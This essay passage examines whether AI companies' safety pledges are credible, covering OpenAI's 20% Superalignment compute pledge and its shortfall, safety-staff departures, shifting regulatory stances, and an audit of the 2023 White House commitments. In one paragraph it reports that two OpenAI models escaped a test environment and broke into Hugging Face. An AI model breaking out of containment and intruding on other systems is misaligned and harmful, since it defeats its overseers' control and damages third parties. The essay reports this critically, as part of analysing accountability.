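Altman's requests to governments had changed by May 2025, when he told senators that staying ahead in AI would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier request for a licensing agency. That summer OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, a California bill requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. In October 2025 it completed its conversion to a for-profit company. The non-profit, which Altman had told the Senate was in charge, now holds about 26 percent of it. Altman defended the change at the Musk trial as the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

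On 21 August 2026 OpenAI reversed course and asked California to make SB 53, by then law, stricter. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet tougher cybersecurity requirements throughout. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thought the extra costs could form a "moat" around established developers, but also that the rules might be necessary.

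OpenAI itself had argued in 2025 that regulation can favor large companies, warning Governor Gavin Newsom about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." That argument is weaker for the law's framework duties, which apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. New duties with the same threshold would apply to Google and Anthropic before any start-up.

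On 23 September, Altman addressed the UN Security Council at a session on AI. By then, he and Anthropic's chief executive were both saying that the most advanced models were dangerous and that governments should regulate them and have them independently tested before release. On 27 September, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that the companies stood to gain influence before the US midterm elections and money from planned stock market listings, in an article that ABC News and PBS News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). In the version carried by Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the leading companies were building a wall around themselves and "using the safety as the reason".

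Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already happening, such as the military use of AI to kill people. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, answered that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and, before passing each limit, show that their safeguards are adequate. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. In a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be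 beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit lies or how a developer would pass the check. Until someone supplies those details, nobody can show that OpenAI has broken its word, and a careless company could have signed the same text. Alongside the post, OpenAI offered a more concrete record of how its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) had changed over time.

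### Sincere warning or positioning

There is a reasonable case that Altman is sincere about safety. He was issuing warnings before OpenAI had a product to sell. The call for stricter rules in August followed an embarrassing failure, which is when a sincere person might be expected to change position. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its warnings in 2026 also contradicted President Trump, who had called talk of such risks a "HOAX", so Altman was no longer telling the most powerful policymaker what he wanted to hear.

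The case that Altman's statements on safety are positioning rests on their timing. He asked for licences when senators were worried about safety and for light regulation when they were worried about losing to China. Marantz says that Altman never attributed his calmer tone of 2025 to reassuring new research, but simply began to describe alignment as a nuisance, like an app that tempts people to waste time. His renewed alarm in 2026 came shortly before a planned share sale. Even the pause is ambiguous, because a company whose models had just broken into another firm's systems would have had legal and commercial reasons to pause whatever its leaders believed.

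Farrow's own view falls between these. He thinks Altman is not a villain and often believes what he is saying when he says it. If so, proving Altman sincere would not help a regulator much, because a belief that shifts with the audience is a poor guide to what the company will do next year.

Evidence about OpenAI's conduct would be more useful than further evidence about Altman's state of mind. If California reopens SB 53, lobbying records could show whether OpenAI's private comments on the wording match its public request, a comparison that was possible in Brussels. Political spending is another source of evidence. In April 2026 Daniel Eth, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that OpenAI's leaders were putting tens of millions of dollars into a super PAC, a fund for election spending, to block AI regulation while the company published proposals in favour of it. Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI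 researcher who had worked on those proposals, conceded that "at this stage these are just words". Donations to candidates who support binding rules would be hard to explain as publicity.

The November proposal could also become a test of whether OpenAI is serious about safety. For that, OpenAI would have to name a limit that its next model might exceed, let an outside body decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and wait for the decision while a competitor went ahead.

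## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

Computing power, or compute, is one of the scarcest resources at an AI company. Researchers need it to train models and run experiments, and customers use it whenever they ask a chatbot a question, so a company that gives its safety researchers a large share has to accept slower products or less revenue. In theory, the share of compute a company gives to safety is therefore a better sign of its seriousness than its chief executive's testimony to a Senate committee.

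### The pledge and how reporters shortened it

On 5 July 2023, seven weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team and hoped to solve the problem within four years. In the first paragraph, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it described the ​commitment as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

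The words "to date" limited the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it bought later. OpenAI did not disclose how much it had secured, whether that included chips on order, or how it would spread the share over the four years. It was also unclear who would get the chips. The first wording suggests the new team would, but the second refers to the whole problem of superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI added that it expected "many teams to contribute".

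Leike kept the qualification on a podcast that month, describing the pledge as "20% of the compute secured so far" (AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). He left it out on Twitter, where he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

Some reporters were careful too. AIwire gave the longer wording almost in full, and The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Without "to date", that seems to include future purchases, and the headline shortened it to a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece for The Information, Shapira described the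 pledge as 20 percent of the company's compute resources, all of it for the team. Tech Brew was still using the short version in April 2026, when it described a pledge of "a fifth of its computing power".

Leaving out "secured to date" makes a one-off allocation sound like a permanent share of all the computing power OpenAI acquires as it grows. The phrase is easy to drop because it looks like a technicality and headlines have little room.

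### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. On 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever left, Leike explained his own resignation in a series of posts. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also asked OpenAI's employees to change its culture. The same day, Goldman (2024) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research.

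Four days later, *Fortune* published an investigation of the pledge, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's quarterly compute budget was far smaller than that. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team down. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

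One source said OpenAI had never set clear metrics for the 20 percent. The team did not know whether the promise meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or one or two percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

The sources disagreed about when the chip shortage started. Five said that access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said that the team had been short of chips from the start. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. When OpenAI broke up the team, it reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained.

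In the *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it received between one and two percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

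This is fairly strong evidence that the team got much less computing power than outsiders expected. However, most of the sources were anonymous, and some of the *New Yorker*'s four may have been among *Fortune*'s six, so the two reports may not be independent. *Fortune*'s sources had a good reason to stay anonymous, since they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Leike also complained about computing power under his own name. OpenAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions, and neither report reproduces a budget document that would settle the exact figure.

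The pledge still seems to have been useful to OpenAI. The *New Yorker* estimated that a fifth of the compute could have been worth more than a billion dollars, and Leike told the magazine that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". A company that cared little about safety could have got the same benefit by making the same promise. In costly-signal terms, the pledge was an installment cost, meaning one that is met over time, and OpenAI faced no penalty beyond bad publicity if it failed to provide the compute.

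### The arithmetic

How far OpenAI fell short of its pledge depends on how fast its computing capacity grew, and the announcement included no figures for that growth. To keep the sums simple, suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year when it made the pledge and that this doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800.

If OpenAI pledged 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, the safety researchers would get 5 units a year. OpenAI might instead have meant to let them use a fifth of its 2023 chips for all four years, which would come to 20 units a year. People who read the short version in the press would have expected a fifth of each year's capacity.

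| Year | Capacity (assumed) | 20 units in total, 5 a year | A fifth of the 2023 chips, 20 units a year | A fifth of each year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 2.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 400 | 1.25% | 5% | 20% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 20% |
| All four years | 1,500 | 20 units (1.3%) | 80 units (5.3%) | 300 units (20%) |

The most generous reading gives safety researchers fifteen times as much computing power as the least generous one. Faster growth would widen the gap. If capacity multiplies by *g* each year, 5 units a year is 5/*g*^(*t*−1) percent of capacity in year *t*. If capacity tripled every year, the share would fall to about 0.2 percent by the fourth year. A company could therefore meet the literal terms of such a promise while its safety researchers' share of its chips fell almost to zero.

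The reported one to two percent is hard to interpret for the same reason. The team was receiving 1 to 2 units of compute a year if the figure refers to a time when OpenAI had 100 units, or 2 to 4 if capacity had already reached 200. An even schedule would have required 5 units a year, so OpenAI delivered between a fifth and four-fifths of what was due, and nobody outside the company can say where in that range the figure falls. Under the third schedule that *Fortune*'s source mentioned, with one or two percent at first and the bulk in the fourth year, OpenAI was on time when it broke up the team, three years before most of the compute would have been due.

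OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but it did not disclose that total, so outsiders could not tell how much it had promised. Much of the press reported the fifth without saying what it was a fifth of. The pledge also covers four years, until July 2027, so OpenAI can still maintain that it will honour it. A promise constrains a careless company only if someone might prove a breach, and the chance of that was close to zero from the beginning. The shortfall became public only because insiders disclosed it.

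Delay may also make the compute less useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among safety research, research that makes models more capable, and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers later risk, so when the extra safety compute comes out of the customers' share, using it early works best in the baseline model. Doing so cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also found that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also makes models more capable. So it was reasonable for OpenAI to promise a share in advance, but it could have included a schedule.

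### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

Two months after *Fortune*'s investigation, Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to OpenAI about the pledge (U.S. Senate, 2024). A footnote in their letter cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article. Even so, they first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

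Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes on 31 July 2024. He wrote that the company had promised AI safety at least 20 percent of "the computing resources we had secured", spread over several years, and was still upholding that promise. He added that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", rather than to one team. By answering yes, OpenAI avoided the question about the percentage.

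Kwon had a point about the team, because OpenAI did say in the 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, a much narrower category than the "AI safety" in his letter. It had also said in 2023 that the new team's work would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If that existing work now counted towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could reach the figure without giving any researcher more compute.

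Press coverage of the reply again left out that the 20 percent applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured when it made the promise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described a promise to allocate 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources over multiple years. Altman encouraged this reading. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, he wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" and left out the words "we had secured". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* then changed "at least" to "up to".

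The senators could have made their letter harder to evade by asking how many chip-hours OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, how many it had since spent on superintelligence alignment, and which teams had used them.

### Counting safety researchers

Staff are easier to count than chips because they can be identified by name and tend to announce when they leave. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, gave *Fortune* the best-known count. He said that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), about 16 were left. OpenAI defines AGI roughly as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout.

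*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named eight of those who had left, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Adding Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo makes eleven of the roughly fourteen departures that Kokotajlo's figures imply, if all eleven belonged to the original 30. Outsiders can therefore check most of the departures, but not the figures of 30 and 16, which depend on Kokotajlo's knowledge of who was working on what, and he had been gone for four months when he gave them. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was proud of its safety record but gave no count of its own.

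Kokotajlo's figures also don't account for members of the Superalignment team who had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, or for other staff working on the safety of existing models. People also disagree about whether the loss mattered. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all prominent AI researchers, as thinking that worries about AI threatening humanity are overhyped. Someone who agrees with them would not think OpenAI more careless for employing fewer people to work on that threat.

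OpenAI has kept rearranging its safety staff since then. Not long after dissolving the Superalignment team, it dissolved its AGI-readiness team, which prepared for the effects of advanced AI on society. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving at the time. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

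A month later, OpenAI disputed reports that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, and other outlets repeated the story. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), published by Engadget, described the change as part of a restructuring. OpenAI then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

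Constantin (2026) added this reply to the top of *OpenAI preparedness team* after the article was published, and admitted that The Next Web should have asked for comment first. The two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate risk areas, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The two sides differ mainly over whether to call this closing a team or reorganising it, so a count of "safety teams dissolved" would depend on whose description the reporter used.

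In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers had accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. In a head count, the dismissals would look the same as three retirements, but the reason for them, which is in dispute, matters far more than the number.

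Comparable counts of safety staff at other companies are hard to find, and ranking companies by them would be unwise. Each company decides who counts as safety staff, so an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for malware may count at one company and not at another. Safety research is also hard to separate from product work. Goldman points out that some techniques for controlling today's chatbots came from researchers who were worried about future systems. A count also gives a new graduate the same weight as a researcher of Sutskever's standing.

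The most serious omission is the safety team's authority within the company. The company's chief scientist had led the Superalignment team, which had about 25 people at the end, yet the team could not get the chips it asked for. A much smaller group that can postpone a launch, and has done so against the wishes of the product staff, would be better evidence that a company is careful.

### The case for moving safety staff into research

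A good argument for what OpenAI did is that researchers who sit with the people building a model see problems early, while they are still easy to fix, and share the developers' compute. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future models. A former head of safety might reasonably object that this did not answer his complaint, but it is also a defensible view about which research works.

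The Superalignment team's history supports the argument to some extent. The team was separate and had its own budget, but it depended on one well-connected leader and lost out when he was gone. The OpenAI researcher known as roon has claimed that by 2026 alignment was one of the company's largest and best-supplied research programmes. If that is true, it also fits the argument, because safety researchers may have got more chips after their separate department was gone.

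However, Constantin observed that after the July changes no single team had a complete view of catastrophic risk. Someone responsible for both research and safety also has to settle conflicts between the two, and outsiders don't see those decisions. An organisation chart can't show whether the arrangement works. A record of launches that safety staff had asked to delay, and of what happened next, would be much better evidence.

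### Resource figures that outsiders could check

Reporters can verify departures, and sometimes a team's membership, from public posts and the names on research papers. They can also estimate a company's total computing capacity, very roughly, from its data centres and chip purchases, but only the company's own records contain the share that goes to safety. At OpenAI, according to Kahn's sources, those records would be the quarterly compute budgets and the refused requests for flex compute. A congressional committee with subpoena power, or the EU's AI Office, could ask for those specific records.

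A company can also publish the share of its compute that it uses for safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* broke down how the company used its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

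Anthropic's 6 percent can't fairly be compared with OpenAI's promised 20 percent, or with the one to two percent that the Superalignment team reportedly got. Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research used half of the company's chips, to take an invented figure, 6 percent of research compute would be 3 percent of the total. Anthropic was also counting all of its safety work, while the OpenAI figures cover one team. And Anthropic's figure comes from a single week in July, which might not be typical. Still, although 6 percent sounds much less impressive than 20, Anthropic gave more detail than OpenAI did in 2023. It stated what the figure was a share of and which dates it covered, so anyone can see what it leaves out, and a later figure on the same basis would show whether the share was rising or falling.

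For now the number is Anthropic's own estimate. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and let them monitor figures like this one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such monitoring could work. Companies would log every job their chips run, including the chip-hours used and details such as the model and user. They would also publish totals by type of use, which auditors could check against the logs. Dean and Larsen designed this to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it mainly needs to separate research that makes models more capable from everything else. They concede that a determined company could get around the basic version, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the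 error would be as large as the safety share Anthropic reported and at least three times what the Superalignment team is said to have received. Such an audit could catch a company that promised 20 percent of its compute and delivered 2 percent, but it would be of little use for distinguishing 3 percent from 5 percent.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* on 6 December 2026 that leading AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors may get a chance to check a pledge like OpenAI's, but they would need the compute logs and a definition of safety work that the company could not widen after making the promise.

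## The 2023 White House commitments

Sixteen days after OpenAI announced its computing pledge, it joined six other companies in a set of promises to the US government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. Under the original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promise to:

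1. test models by red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, using both their own staff and outside experts
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and disloyal staff
4. encourage outsiders to find and report problems, for example by paying rewards
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
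6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. A company slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the pledge didn't cover. The companies that joined in September agreed to a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which closes this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one. The revised text is looser in other ways, since companies have to pay attention to risks such as weapons and hacking only "where relevant" to the model, and they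 share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allow.

### How officials and reporters presented the pledges

In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, given at a six-minute event with the companies' leaders, Biden (2023) called the commitments "real" and "concrete" and said the companies would implement them immediately. He added that managing the risks would take new laws and oversight, and the White House text described the pledges as only a first step towards binding obligations. Biden didn't mention that the testing promises covered only models beyond the existing frontier, so a listener could easily have thought they applied to every new product.

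Some headlines made the pledges sound firmer than they were. Fortune (2023) ran an Associated Press report under a headline that called them "safety rules", but the report noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. It also quoted James Steyer of the non-profit Common Sense Media, who said that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. The title of Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) suggests that the protections already existed. By contrast, the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies voluntarily commit to better safety and transparency* also warned that the companies "can ignore pledges if they want".

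### An audit of sixteen companies

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues published the first comprehensive check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, for 480 scores in total. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not news reports, leaks or outside research. Two of them independently scored every item and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, whether it had broken the commitment or just not disclosed what it did.

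The published version gives an average of 53.3 percent in its results and 54 percent in its abstract. Abstracts elsewhere give 52 or 53 percent.

| Company | Joined | All 30 indicators | Red-teaming | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 100% | 67% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 67% | 33% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 33% | 67% |
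| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% | 0% | 100% (by default) |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 33% | 0% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | 0% | 0% |
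| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main text lists both Palantir and Scale AI at 37 percent, but the average of 53.3 percent is correct only if calculated from the higher figures in its detailed results.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership helped a company meet two of the 30 indicators, but that accounts for at most 7 points of the 33-point gap between the groups.

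The averages for each commitment varied even more than those for companies.

| Commitment | Average | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Eight companies without audio or image models got full marks by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five reported tests for severe risks |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
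| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a US government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company scored for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
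| Model weights | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero, or ten if Palantir gets credit by default |

The two figures for model weights differ because Palantir is scored differently in each. The 17 percent in the abstract counts it among eleven companies that scored zero. The 22.9 percent in the results counts it as having full marks, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models and so has no such weights to protect.

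### From pledge to score

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* cites warnings from senior US officials that China and other adversaries might try to steal weights. The companies therefore promised, among other things, to restrict access to weights to "those whose job function requires it".

To turn this into an indicator, Wang and colleagues required evidence of access controls specifically for model weights, so controls on data or code did not count. OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls access to sensitive resources including model weights. Cohere failed because it had restricted access to its cloud infrastructure rather than to model weights specifically. Anthropic failed because its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically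 mention restricting access to weights.

Google and Microsoft passed this indicator with evidence that seems no more specific than Anthropic's. Google's evidence came from a general document on how it protects its production services, and Microsoft's described access controls for its "AI technology". Another scorer might well have failed both companies or passed Anthropic. The indicator is worth only about 3 points of a company's total score, but a third of its score for protecting weights.

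### What a low or high score means

The commitments required companies to publish reports on their models, including their red-teaming and safety procedures, but not to report how they kept their other promises. A company could keep those other promises and still score zero on them by disclosing nothing. It would have a good reason not to disclose how it protects model weights, since a detailed account would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure must be possible. Several of the companies that scored zero, including Meta and Stability AI, had also made the weights of the audited models freely available, so protecting those weights mattered only until release.

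The audit's scoring was stricter than the pledge required for at least one commitment. Companies promised either to set up rewards for reporting flaws in their AI systems or to include them in an existing reward programme. The audit scored these options as two separate indicators, so a company that kept its promise could get 50 percent. If either option had earned full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50 percent instead of 34 percent.

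Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Inflection got four of its eleven points by default, because the watermarking commitment did not apply to its models. Default points like these make up about one in seven of all the points in the detailed results. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

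OpenAI's score of 83 percent warrants the same caution. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team seven months before the cut-off date, but the audit excluded evidence from insiders, including their reports that the team never got the computing power it was promised. OpenAI still received the point for advancing safety research because it had written a safety framework. The score measures how well a company documents its safety work, which is useful to know, but a company can improve its documentation more easily than the work itself.

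### Reviews by journalists and the Brennan Center

In July 2024, a year after the pledges, *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all except Inflection answered. According to the Benton Institute's summary (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*), the magazine found more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear whether the companies would have done this anyway. The magazine also interviewed Merve Hickok of the University of Michigan, who is quoted as saying that technology companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI (Hindi, 2024, *Hickok*).

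Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* relied more on outside critics. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the *Post*. The audit gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, based largely on documents about a later model, o1.

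The two checks contradict each other on one point, OpenAI's bug bounty. Transformer reported that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models, and treated this as a broken commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because it had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". Their source dates from 2023, before Transformer's article, so a later change to the programme is unlikely to explain the difference. A policymaker checking whether OpenAI had kept this promise would have had to read the programme's rules.

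In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to the companies that had signed the White House commitments, a separate accord on AI in elections, or both. It asked for a written account of what each had done, preferably commitment by commitment, by 16 January. Amazon's answer, from Ellen Schrantz (2025), arrived twelve days late and described the company's red-teaming and watermarking in general terms, without going through the numbered commitments.

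Google did go through the commitments in a reply that the Brennan Center published with Schrantz's. On model weights, it described its general security framework and a new industry coalition, but not who could get access to the weights. It listed newer pledges as evidence that it had kept its earlier ones, citing the Seoul safety commitments for information sharing and the election accord for watermarking.

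The resulting brief, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), covered the election accord and concluded that voluntary commitments were "no substitute for enforceable regulations and external oversight".

### The case for the pledges

The strongest argument for the commitments is that they came quickly. Biden met most of the companies' leaders in May 2023 and had an agreed text by July, when the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was still promising to introduce a bill. The contents were also sensible. Caleb Withers, writing for CNAS (2023), welcomed their emphasis on testing by outsiders, because nobody had an easy way to find all of a model's dangerous capabilities.

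Supporters also saw the pledges as prototypes for rules. Amazon's head of public policy, Shannon Kellogg, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that they had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and other governments. Some evidence supports this. Biden followed the pledges with an executive order imposing mandatory requirements. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. The White House then secured commitments from companies to combat sexual images made with AI, with different duties for different companies, which fixed a weakness of the 2023 text. Red-teaming and the protection of weights also reappeared in later international codes. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the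 voluntary pledges.

David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, told a Senate subcommittee that the White House commitments were positive but not enough. He gave the example of Facebook's decision in 2018 to show users fewer viral videos, which left an opening for TikTok. Facebook and Instagram later brought such videos back to compete. If he is right, signing can be a poor guide to how a company will act, because even one that signs in good faith may abandon the commitments when a less careful rival takes its customers.

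### What a signature told a policymaker

Signing the commitments was weak evidence that a company worked carefully. Signatories' audit scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent and were, on average, about 16 points from the mean. Apple's 13 percent is partly due to timing, since it signed only five months before the audit's cut-off. But Inflection signed on the first day and scored 37 percent, lower than most of the companies that joined in September.

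The early signatories averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the September group. The gap probably reflects which companies the White House approached first more than how keen they were. The audit scored only signatories, so it cannot show whether they were more careful than other developers.

A careless company had little reason not to sign the commitments. It got to appear with the president and received headlines about safety, and the White House set up no system for checking what it did next. Much of the wording was also too vague for anyone to prove a breach. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with the US AI Safety Institute were more informative, because they let an outsider examine the models and only two of the sixteen signatories had them.

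Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did about each one and what they changed because of it. The first seven companies' reports would have been due in January 2024, 21 months before the audit appeared.

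## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first White House commitments, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's press release said the agreement "commits companies" to transparency about their approach to safety.

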